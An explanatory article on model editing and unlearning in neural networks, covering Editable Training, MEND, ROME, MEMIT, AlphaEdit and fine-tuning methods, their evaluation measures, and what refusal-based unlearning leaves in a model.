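# "Editable Neural Networks" and model editing as a safety tool

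## Training a network so that its mistakes can be corrected later

Model editing means changing a trained neural network so that it behaves differently on chosen inputs and the same on all others. The usual purpose is to correct a mistake, such as an image classifier labelling a bird as a plane or a language model naming a former prime minister as the current one, without changing the network's other answers. Researchers now apply the same idea to larger goals, such as removing dangerous knowledge from language models or suppressing harmful behaviour. For those uses, it matters a great deal whether the edit has done what it appears to have done.

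In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues proposed a way to train neural networks in general so that anyone who later finds a mistake can correct it quickly and with few side effects. They called the method Editable Training, though later papers usually call it ENN. The five authors worked at the Russian technology company Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, and they published the paper at ICLR 2020, a major machine-learning conference.

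A network's weights are the adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, that determine which output it computes from an input. Gradient descent shifts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Correcting a single mistake is hard because in most architectures every prediction depends on all the weights, so a shift large enough to change the answer for one photograph can spoil the answers for others.

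Practitioners had two ways around this problem, and Sinitsin and colleagues considered both inadequate. The first is to add the corrected example to the training data and retrain from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. The second is to keep a lookup table of exceptions that replaces the network's output on known problem inputs. The table takes little computation, but it fails when the input changes even slightly, because a photograph of the same object from another angle, or the same question in other words, no longer matches the entry.

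The authors were motivated by practical safety. They write that a single misclassified image could be fatal for a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, and they cite a news story about a man whom police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning". They do not discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. Sinitsin has since worked on other subjects, including a way to run several language-model workers in parallel, described in Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025*, and the memory of AI agents, in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026).

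### What an edit has to achieve

Write θ for the network's weights. An editor is a function Edit(θ, l_e) that takes the weights and a constraint l_e and returns new weights θ′, chosen so that l_e(θ′) ≤ 0. The constraint expresses the correction somebody wants. For a classifier that ought to give image x the label y_ref, Sinitsin and colleagues use

l_e(θ) = max_i log p(y_i | x, θ) − log p(y_ref | x, θ)

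This is the gap, in log-probability, between whichever class currently comes top and the class that should.

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a bird and computes p(plane) = 0.7 and p(bird) = 0.2, with the other classes sharing the remaining 0.1. The constraint for "bird" is then ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. The editor computes the gradient of this value with respect to the weights and takes a step downhill. If "plane" falls to 0.5 and "bird" rises to 0.4, the value is now ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, which is still above zero, so the editor takes another step. Once "bird" is the top class, the maximum in the formula is the probability of "bird" itself, so the two terms cancel, l_e equals zero, and the editor stops. A probability of 0.46 for "bird" against 0.45 for "plane" satisfies the constraint just as well as 0.99 for "bird".

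"Editable Neural Networks" sets three requirements for a usable editor. Reliability means that the edited model gives the wanted output on the input targeted by the edit, so that l_e(θ′) ≤ 0 holds. Locality means that the model behaves as before on unrelated inputs. Efficiency means that the edit takes little time and memory. For classifiers, the paper measures locality by how many inputs in a control set of other inputs change predicted class after the edit, and the aim is to minimize that number.

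Later work on language models added a fourth requirement, generality, which means that the correction should also hold for rephrasings and other inputs to which it ought to apply. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model edited to answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" correctly. The edited model should also answer "Who is the UK PM?" correctly, and its answer to a question about Lionel Messi's team should not change. Reliability, locality and generality remain the standard criteria, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines them in much the same way.

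### Rehearsing the edit during training

Plain gradient descent can already edit any network. Editable Training adds a search for starting weights from which a few gradient steps can make the edit with little damage. It belongs to meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model so that it will later learn well.

In each round of training, the procedure draws an input and a target label, which together define a constraint l_e. It then simulates an edit by running up to k steps of gradient descent on l_e, which gives temporary weights θ′. It scores the result on whether the edit succeeded and how far the network's other predictions moved. Finally, it works out how changing the original weights θ would have improved the simulated edit, makes that change, and discards θ′.

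The score is a sum of three terms:

L_base(θ) + c_edit · L_edit(θ) + c_loc · L_loc(θ)

L_base is the ordinary training loss, which rewards good performance on the task. L_edit is max(0, l_e(θ′)), which is zero if the simulated edit succeeded within k steps and otherwise equals the remaining gap, so it rewards both reliability and speed. L_loc rewards locality. It is the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after the simulated edit, averaged over ordinary inputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The constants c_edit and c_loc set the weights of L_edit and L_loc relative to L_base.

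The unusual step is the last one in each round, in which the procedure backpropagates through the edit. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing how a loss depends on each weight. It applies here because a gradient step is itself a differentiable function of the weights it starts from. With a single step of size α, the edited weights are θ′ = θ − α∇l_e(θ), and the gradient of any loss L(θ′) with respect to the original weights is

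(I − αH) ∇L(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of l_e at θ. The H term is what separates this from ordinary training. It carries information about how the edit itself would have come out had the starting weights been slightly different. The procedure also learns the step size α by gradient descent, along with the weights.

Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training on a small image dataset, even with edits confined to one part of the network, and Mitchell and colleagues later found that it used too much memory for very large language models. Another weakness is that L_loc is a penalty. As De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) objected in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, a penalty discourages the edited model from drifting away from the original but does not prevent it.

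### The experiments on images

The main measure of locality in these experiments is drawdown, which is how much an edit worsens performance on other inputs. For classifiers, Sinitsin and colleagues compute it as the absolute difference between the error rates on the whole test set before and after an edit, averaged over many separate edits.

"Editable Neural Networks" first tests the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using ResNet-18, a standard image network. Each of 1,000 edits forced the network to assign a randomly chosen label to one test image. On an ordinarily trained network, plain gradient descent over all the weights produced a drawdown of 3.8%. With the same training, an editor that changed only the third of the network's four main blocks and used RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately, reduced drawdown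 to 1.77%. Editable Training with this editor reduced it further to 0.86%, and the network's ordinary error rate barely changed (6.31% against 6.3%).

Roughly half of the original damage therefore disappeared without any change to the network's training. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for what the network has already learned, reduced an ordinary network's drawdown further, to 1.24%, though about 2% of the edits then failed. Editable Training's drawdown was about 30% lower than that, a smaller advantage than it has over plain gradient descent. Making c_loc, the weight on locality, ten times larger reduced drawdown to 0.65% but raised the ordinary error rate to 7.19%.

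Training a large network from scratch so that it can be edited later is often impractical. For ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, "Editable Neural Networks" therefore started from trained networks and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further). Here L_base penalized changes to the network's original outputs. The paper tested both editing an existing block and adding an extra layer near the end of the network and editing only that. Because fine-tuning a network on its own outputs (a form of distillation) might help by itself, a control network received this treatment without the two editing terms. The table gives the average drawdown on 50,000 validation images after 1,000 edits to random labels. DenseNet-169 is a deeper network than ResNet-18.

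| Training before the edit | ResNet-18, existing block | ResNet-18, extra layer | DenseNet-169, existing block | DenseNet-169, extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-trained model | 3.89% | 9.18% | 5.20% | 9.05% |
| Distillation control | no figure | 2.80% | no figure | 1.67% |
| Editable Training | 3.78% | 0.57% | 4.47% | 0.96% |

The best edit of the ordinary ResNet-18 gave a drawdown of 3.89%, and the best result with Editable Training was 0.57%. On 50,000 images, these are average shifts of 1,945 and 285 in the number of errors. The large gain required an extra layer. When the editor changed an existing block instead, Editable Training reduced drawdown only from 3.89% to 3.78%. With an extra layer, the distillation control already reached 2.80%, so the fair measure of what the editing terms contribute is the fall from 2.80% to 0.57%, a factor of about five. On DenseNet-169,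 the same comparison gives a factor of less than two.

The fine-tuning took under 48 hours on one consumer graphics card, and a single edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

People rarely need to give an image a random label, so "Editable Neural Networks" also includes a more realistic test. It uses Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that neural networks find especially hard. The pre-trained network classified fewer than 1% of them correctly. Each of 1,000 edits changed the network's label for a photograph to the true one. Drawdown was 4.54% for the pre-trained ResNet-18, 1.62% for the distillation control and 0.314% for a network that had rehearsed random edits. It fell to 0.146% when the network rehearsed labels that it ranked about as high as it usually ranks the true labels of such hard photographs. Rehearsing on 6,500 actual photographs from the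 collection did no better, at 0.167%. This suggests that a developer need not know in advance which mistakes the network will make, only roughly how low it tends to rank the right answers.

"Editable Neural Networks" also tested whether corrections carried over to similar images. For each of the 1,000 photographs, the authors found the most similar image in the test set, edited the network on five altered versions of the photograph, and checked its labels for five altered versions of the similar image. The network gave the new label in 86.7% of cases after rehearsing random edits and in 85.9% after rehearsing realistic ones. This is the paper's only evidence on generality, and it is hard to interpret because the authors give no figure for an ordinarily trained network and do not report how many of the similar images showed the same kind of object. If the similar image showed something else,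 the new label was a side effect, but the authors counted it as a success.

They also applied edits one after another, and report that the network coped although its training had only ever rehearsed one at a time.

### Translation

The method does not depend on images, and the last experiment applied it to a German-to-English translation model. Each edit consisted of a source sentence, the desired translation, and a set of alternative translations. An edit succeeded if the model gave the desired translation a higher probability than any alternative. The editor changed only the final layer of the decoder, the part of the model that produces the English text.

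"Editable Neural Networks" measures drawdown in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. Drawdown fell from 0.76 points with ordinary training to 0.17 with Editable Training, while translation quality before any edit stayed about the same (34.77 and 34.81). Part of that improvement may come from the step size. The run with a drawdown of 0.17 used smaller editing steps and needed 5.5 on average, compared with 2.35 for the ordinary model, which was not tested with small steps. At equal step size, drawdown fell from 0.76 to 0.35. The preferred translations were sampled from a translation model, so the experiment tested whether an edit could change the output and did not use human corrections of actual errors.

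### What these measures miss

The training objective has no term that rewards a correction for spreading to other inputs that share the mistake. L_edit is computed only on the edited input, and L_loc penalizes any change on ordinary inputs. The network was therefore not trained to produce any spread seen in the similar-image test.

Most of the edits used random labels, so outside the test with hard photographs, the experiments mainly show that a network can easily be made to give an arbitrary answer. Random labels are a reasonable stress test, and perhaps even a severe one, since the network trained on random edits had lower drawdown on realistic corrections (0.314%) than on random ones (0.57%). But changing the label for one image only shows that the network's output for that image is easy to change, not that the edit altered whatever caused the mistake.

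Drawdown is a difference between two averages, so it can miss changes in individual predictions. If an edit turns 300 right answers wrong and 300 wrong answers right, drawdown is zero even though 600 predictions have changed. It also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Oddly, the formula for locality in *Editable Neural Networks* counts changed predictions and would have caught all of these. De Cao and colleagues objected in 2021 that the 2020 experiments measured success and overall deterioration but did not check whether individual predictions stayed the same or whether equivalent inputs received the new answer. The second objection is slightly too strong, since the experiments included a test on similar images. The first is right, and it matters to anyone who wants to rely on an examination of the model made before the edit. More recent work tends to compare the original and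 edited models directly. *HoReN* (2026), for example, scores locality by the share of output tokens (words or pieces of words) that are identical before and after editing. It is also disputed whether even these tests are strict enough.

An average over the whole test set can also hide damage concentrated in one class. Sinitsin and colleagues found that edits to an ordinary network did the most harm on images of the same class as the edited one. If a rise of 1.77 points in overall error fell entirely on one of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes, the error rate in that class would rise by 17.7 points. The researchers hypothesize that Editable Training reduces this concentration, based on a map of which edits have similar effects.

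*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) addresses some of these gaps. In this study, a language-model agent inspects an image network's weights and rewrites some of them directly, without gradient descent. Each edit targets a whole group of images, such as one species of bird, and is tested on images the agent never saw. The score is the share of target images that come out as intended minus the share of other images that the edit disturbs. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset, task and network, a version of Editable Training that simulates changes to the final layer scored 0.71 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as editor and 0.68 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 for ordinary training.

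So the preparation still helps, though unevenly, with an editor that nobody had in mind in 2020. On one hard task, correcting a confusion between two groups of ImageNet classes, it raised Astra's score from 0.46 to 0.81. On another, correcting misclassified sketches, it lowered Opus's from 0.81 to 0.65. Ropinski and Kranz also propose a successor, Edit-Ready Training, which rehearses the kind of change that language models make by hand. Its average scores, 0.74 and 0.72, were higher than the older method's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With every training method they tried, editing reduced the networks' accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 percentage points.

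## Correcting a wrong fact in a language model

In 2021, a language model trained in 2019 was likely to name Theresa May as the UK's prime minister, although Boris Johnson had replaced her. A developer who wants to correct this has one question, its new answer, and a model with millions or billions of weights. The developer can prepare the model for edits in advance, train a separate editor, compute a change to the layer where the model appears to recall the fact, or train the model a little further on the new answer.

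### Training an editor instead of the model

Editable Training prepares a model for edits by changing the model itself, which takes too much memory for a large language model. Learning from a simulated edit requires second derivatives of the editing loss (the H term in the formula above). The procedure also has to hold a copy of the original model in memory so that it can keep the new outputs close to the old ones.

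"Fast Model Editing at Scale", by Mitchell and colleagues, proposes MEND, a method that leaves the model unchanged until somebody wants an edit. MEND trains small separate networks to turn the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a better update. This training needs no second derivatives, because its loss depends on the small networks' weights and not on the model's starting weights. It also needs no second copy of the model, because the original doesn't change during training.

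A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and its gradient has as many entries, far too many for a small network to process. But for a single token the gradient is always the product δuᵀ of two vectors, where u holds the layer's inputs and δ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. That is only 20,000 numbers. MEND's networks take u and δ, return altered versions ũ and δ̃, and the edited weights are

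W − α δ̃ũᵀ

with a learned step size α. For longer texts, MEND adds up the updates for the separate tokens. The networks start out returning their input unchanged, so MEND begins as plain fine-tuning and improves from there.

A developer trains the editor on sample edits, each with a rephrased question and an unrelated one. The loss rewards the edited model for giving the new answer to the rephrased question and penalizes any shift in its output on the unrelated one. The editor is therefore trained for generality, which was not a training goal in Editable Training. Training takes less than a day on one graphics card, even for models with more than 10 billion weights. An edit then requires only the question and the new answer, and it changes weights in the last few layers.

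Editable Training, the older method, performed well on small models in the 2021 comparison by Mitchell and colleagues. They measured edit success, the average accuracy on edited inputs and their rephrasings. On distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, Editable Training scored 0.93 and MEND 0.86, and Editable Training also did less damage to the model's other predictions. For single edits to BART-base, a question-answering model, Editable Training scored 0.99 and MEND 0.98. With 25 simultaneous edits, however, Editable Training fell to 0.35 and MEND only to 0.89. With 125, the scores were 0.11 and 0.67.

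Mitchell and colleagues could not run Editable Training on models with billions of weights, though they used their own version and had not optimized its memory use. They also point out that the training can change a model's predictions before anyone has made an edit. A developer who has already tested a model for safety would then have to test it again.

KnowledgeEditor, which De Cao and colleagues published in the same year, also doesn't train the model in advance to be editable. It trains a separate network that reads the correction and produces a mask to rescale the gradient. The method worked on small question-answering and fact-checking models, but its edit success was 0.04 or lower on the four models of 2.7 to 11 billion weights that Mitchell and colleagues tested. MEND scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on the same four models. Plain fine-tuning reached 0.87 on the largest, 0.02 below MEND.

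An edit can also affect answers it should not. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, MEND corrected the name of Mexico's president to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model then gave the same name for the vice president.

### Rewriting the layer where the model recalls the fact

Locate-then-edit methods start from a claim about how language models work. A transformer, the usual architecture, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, that matter when it completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

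"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" ran a language model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. The second added noise to the numbers that represent the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its value from the first run. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

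Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers act as a store of facts. The second weight matrix W in such a layer maps a key k, a vector that represents the subject, to a value m = Wk, a vector that carries the information the model retrieves about that subject. Correcting a fact requires an update Δ that brings (W + Δ)k close to a new value m* while other keys still return their old values.

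Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this in three steps:

1. It computes the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the results.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value m* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's completion of "The UK is a" (or whatever the subject is) the same, because the value also carries everything else the model recalls about the UK at that point.
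3. It computes Δ with a formula that steers the change away from directions common among other keys, which it estimates from Wikipedia text.

A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let W be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The key for France is (1, 0), and the key for the UK is (0.6, 0.8). They overlap, as one would expect for two countries. Suppose the value that produces "Boris Johnson" is (0.6, 1.8), so the edit must add (0, 1) to the UK's output. The simplest update is

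Δ = (m* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which here is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The UK's second coordinate becomes 0.8 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.8, as intended. But the output for France changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6), because its key shares a direction with the UK's.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) allows only updates that give zero when multiplied by the keys it is meant to preserve. If France's is the only such key, the first column of Δ must be zero. The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1.25) satisfies this. The UK's output is again (0.6, 1.8), since 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.8, and France's stays at (1, 0).

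Protecting some keys can make the edit affect others more. The output for a third key, (0, 1), which was not listed for preservation, shifts by 0.8 under the simple update and by 1.25 under AlphaEdit's. The closer the edited key is to a preserved one, the larger the update must be. If the UK key were (0.995, 0.1), the update's entry of 1.25 would have to be 10.

In real models, the keys and values of many facts form the columns of matrices. Write K₁ for the keys to edit, K₀ for those to preserve, K_p for those of earlier edits, and R for the gap between the wanted and the current values. MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing thousands of facts at once across several layers, uses the first of these formulas, and AlphaEdit the second:

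Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

P projects onto the permitted directions, and I comes from a penalty on large updates, which the example left out. In the example, MEMIT's formula gives the same matrix as AlphaEdit's because one matrix can satisfy both keys exactly. With many keys, no matrix can satisfy them all exactly, and MEMIT's formula allows some error on the old facts to get the new ones right.

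AlphaEdit preserves existing knowledge only approximately, and its guarantee covers only what Fang and colleagues' sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts represents. The keys for that many facts leave hardly any direction exactly free, so the method treats a direction as free if the preserved keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01).

Their results fit this reading. They made 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues had compiled. Afterwards, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the correct answer in 67.9% of cases, down from 89.5% before the edits. With MEMIT, that share fell to 51.6%.

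Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. They also found that an edited model invents details to match the edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. The ROME edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, but edits made with plain fine-tuning, KnowledgeEditor and MEND all did.

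### The damage from many successive edits

Developers will often want to correct more than one fact. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied edits one after another and tracked scores on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. Most methods preserved these abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, the models output only empty strings or random characters, whatever the input. Scores on the two safety tests, one for truthfulness and one for recognizing toxic text, also fell, in some cases after only dozens of edits.

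AlphaEdit lasts longer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main scores after 2,000 edits on the three models that Fang and colleagues had used, then tested four models up to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four preferred the new answer in only 48 to 49% of cases, which is no better than chance. But GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real or a measurement error, so the exact breaking point is uncertain.

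The decline in other abilities is easier to interpret. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by the end. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model's score on it dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned refusals.

Whether AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because the latter two arrange or rescale their feed-forward parts differently.

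### Fine-tuning with more care

For years, papers on model editing used plain fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline. An early exception was *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024), which matched or beat specialized editors on large sets of edits with two small modifications to ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) then explained why the baseline had looked so weak. Earlier implementations trained the model on one correction until it gave the new answer, then moved on to the next and never went back, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead passes over the whole set several times.

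With 1,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B, this change alone raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%. The model's average score on standard tests of general ability rose from 28.3 to 39.3, still far below the unedited model's 57.3. Computing each update from a batch of corrections instead of a single one closed much of the remaining gap.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Llama 3 8B at each of 160 places, and nearly all of them gave almost perfect success on the edited questions. This weakens the case for locating a fact before editing it, because a successful edit at one place does not show that the model had stored the fact there. Meng and colleagues had a better argument, because ROME's edits generalized best in the middle layers. But fine-tuned edits generalized best in the early layers, and generalization dipped in the middle ones. The question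 remains open because the two studies used different models and different kinds of update. A developer who only wants a correction to work does not need to settle it.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes one chosen part of the model, usually a single feed-forward matrix. The table gives results for 3,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B. The corrections come from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions with rephrasings. RLEdit builds on MEND and trains its editor on a model that has already been edited.

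| Method | Success on edited questions | Success on rephrasings | General ability (57.3 before editing) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF's success rate on edited questions averaged 33.7 percentage points above that of the next best method across three models and three datasets. On a model with 72 billion weights, it made 100,000 corrections with 99.8% success, and the model's general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. LocFT-BF did worse when irrelevant text preceded the question, as in CounterFact's test of generality, where it scored 33.2% on Llama 3 8B and MEMIT scored 48.5%. Yang, Tang and colleagues report, however, that it overtakes MEMIT once its training data includes such texts.

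The comparison favours LocFT-BF in two ways. First, LocFT-BF had all the corrections from the start, while its rivals received them as they arrived. When a new correction arrives, the developer has to add it to the set and fine-tune again, though at 0.27 seconds per edit this would take only about 14 minutes for 3,000 corrections. Second, and more important for safety, the study measured general ability but not locality. Like drawdown, an average over standard tests can hide many changed answers.

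### How often the correction appears in an ordinary answer

Many of the high success rates reported in this field come from tests that don't reflect how people use language models. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from three standard question-answering datasets, kept those that a model got wrong, and edited in the right answers one at a time, starting from the original model for each edit. Edited this way, Llama-2-7b-chat answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average across six editing methods. The researchers note that earlier papers had reported 96.8%.

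Individual methods varied widely around the average. Fine-tuning reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and MEND 33.3%. Two methods that store edits in a separate memory reached 21.6% and 1.2%.

The main cause of the gap is teacher forcing. In ordinary use, a language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all the answer's tokens in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains.

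Suppose an edited model is asked "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" The correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the model would begin with "Albert", and a user would probably read "Albert Einstein". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator counts one miss but still supplies "Wilhelm" as the preceding word. The model then easily predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen", so it scores two out of three even though it would not have given that answer on its own.

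Teacher forcing also reveals how long the answer should be. One edited model answered this question by repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. A test that stops after three words counts this as perfect. Another model, asked about April Fools' Day, gave the expected "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang, Sun and colleagues changed the conditions of the test separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. For ROME, their results form a sequence in which each row adds one change to those above it:

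| Condition | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, with the bare question as input | 98.5% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| A second language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% |
| The answer runs until the model ends it | 55.6% |

The largest drop, almost 23 points, comes from letting the model finish its own answer. The judge had instructions to reject repetition as well as false statements, so some of these failures are answers that start with the right fact and then ramble. Both kinds of failure are serious in a product, but the 55.6% is somewhat too harsh as a measure of whether the edit replaced the fact.

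The results are much worse when edits accumulate. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, each of three models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly when edited with ROME or MEMIT, and none when edited with MEND. MEND's editor was trained to correct the original model, which the earlier edits had changed.

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested LocFT-BF without teacher forcing, which is stricter, so its 99% score on edited questions does not have this flaw. Its scores on rephrased ZsRE questions were lower, ranging from 49.6% to 75.8% across the three models, so a user who words the question differently would not get the corrected answer in about a quarter to a half of cases.

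## Removing knowledge and harmful behaviour

All the methods described so far replace one answer with another, but for safety, developers often want to remove knowledge instead. Suppose a chatbot has learned a private person's home address from its training data. A developer could edit the model to give a false address, train it to decline the question, or try to make it unable to produce the address at all. Each of these keeps the address from a user who simply asks for it, so asking does not show which one was used. But only a model that no longer contains the address protects the person from somebody who keeps trying, or who downloads the model and trains it further.

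Unlearning means making a trained model lose specified knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. Researchers also use the word for training a model to refuse, without actually removing the knowledge or abilities.

### Setting the new answer to "I don't know"

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats removal as a special case of model editing. The usual definition of unlearning requires the model to stop giving its old answers to one group of questions, the forget set, and to answer the others, the retain set, as before. It doesn't specify what the model should output instead, so random characters would satisfy it. Editing requires a target output, which Li, Wang and colleagues set to a sentence such as "I don't know". Any existing editor can then perform the unlearning.

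They tried this on Llama2-7B with 40 questions to forget, drawn from a collection about authors and world facts. They measured word overlap, the share of words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer. It was 0.82 before any change. An ideal method would bring it to 0 on the forget set and leave it at about 0.82 on the retain set.

| Method | Forget set | Forget set, rephrased | Retain set |
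|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

WISE is an editor that stores its changes in a side memory of extra weights. Gradient ascent and gradient difference come from the unlearning literature. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the old answers less likely, and gradient difference does the same but also trains on the retain set to preserve the model's performance on it.

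AlphaEdit did best overall. ROME and gradient ascent removed the 40 answers only by wrecking the model. ROME's problem was the number of separate edits, which unlearning can reduce because many questions can share one refusal. When Li, Wang and colleagues joined questions in groups of five and made one edit per group, ROME did about as well as AlphaEdit on 80 questions.

The ranking changes with the model and the kind of knowledge. On Mistral-7B, WISE left an overlap of 0.13 on the retain set, and AlphaEdit left 0.26 on the forget set. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 400 questions about invented contracts until it answered them perfectly, then tried to remove 20 of the answers. AlphaEdit reduced overlap on those 20 to 0.05, but overlap on the retain set fell from 1.0 to 0.25. A method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers did far better overall, leaving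 an overlap of 0.18 on the 20 answers and 0.86 on the retain set.

Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models may hold knowledge from fine-tuning differently from knowledge from pretraining. A simpler explanation may be that AlphaEdit protects the directions a model uses for a sample of Wikipedia facts, and Wikipedia does not contain the invented contracts. Either way, a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own documents should not expect the result in the table.

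### What a refusal leaves in the model

Training a model to answer a question with "I don't know" changes its response, but the training objective doesn't reward erasing the fact. The model can fully satisfy that objective by detecting the question and refusing to answer, with the fact still in its weights.

Word overlap cannot show whether AlphaEdit removed the facts or only hid them, because it measures only the output. Li, Wang and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, but this is a poor guide to what a model still knows, since it was 0.59 for the model that gradient ascent had wrecked. It was 0.35 after both AlphaEdit and GRACE, an editor that had left most of the answers in place, but that match is therefore weak evidence that AlphaEdit only hid the facts. Their study is good evidence that editing can produce refusals, but it provides little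 evidence about whether editing removes knowledge.

Other evidence is less ambiguous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments in which a small amount of further training restored what unlearning had supposedly removed. In some of them, the training data was harmless and unrelated to the removed topic. Such data could not have taught the model the missing knowledge, so the model must still have had it. Barez and colleagues conclude that methods based on fine-tuning or simple changes to the weights typically "mask rather than eliminate" an ability.

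*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the knowledge under ordinary prompting. At the second depth, the model's internal representation of the knowledge is weakened. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the forget set. None of the methods in the survey, which covers work up to mid-2026, achieves true forgetting.

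Whether suppressing knowledge is enough depends on who might want it. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression enough when the goal is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text word for word in ordinary use. For personal data, such as a person's address, they ask for at least weakened representations, and for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, they ask for true forgetting.

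Even true forgetting might not be enough to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which draws on many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost one dangerous procedure may be able to work it out again from ordinary chemistry or programming it still knows. A model retrained without the procedure could do the same, even though it would pass the test for true forgetting. Removing the ordinary knowledge as well would make the model useless to chemists and programmers.

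Removal can also weaken other protections. Removing information about how a security flaw works, for example, may cause a model to miss that flaw in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues therefore think unlearning is most promising for deleting specific personal data and least promising for controlling what a model can do. They recommend it as one safety measure among several.

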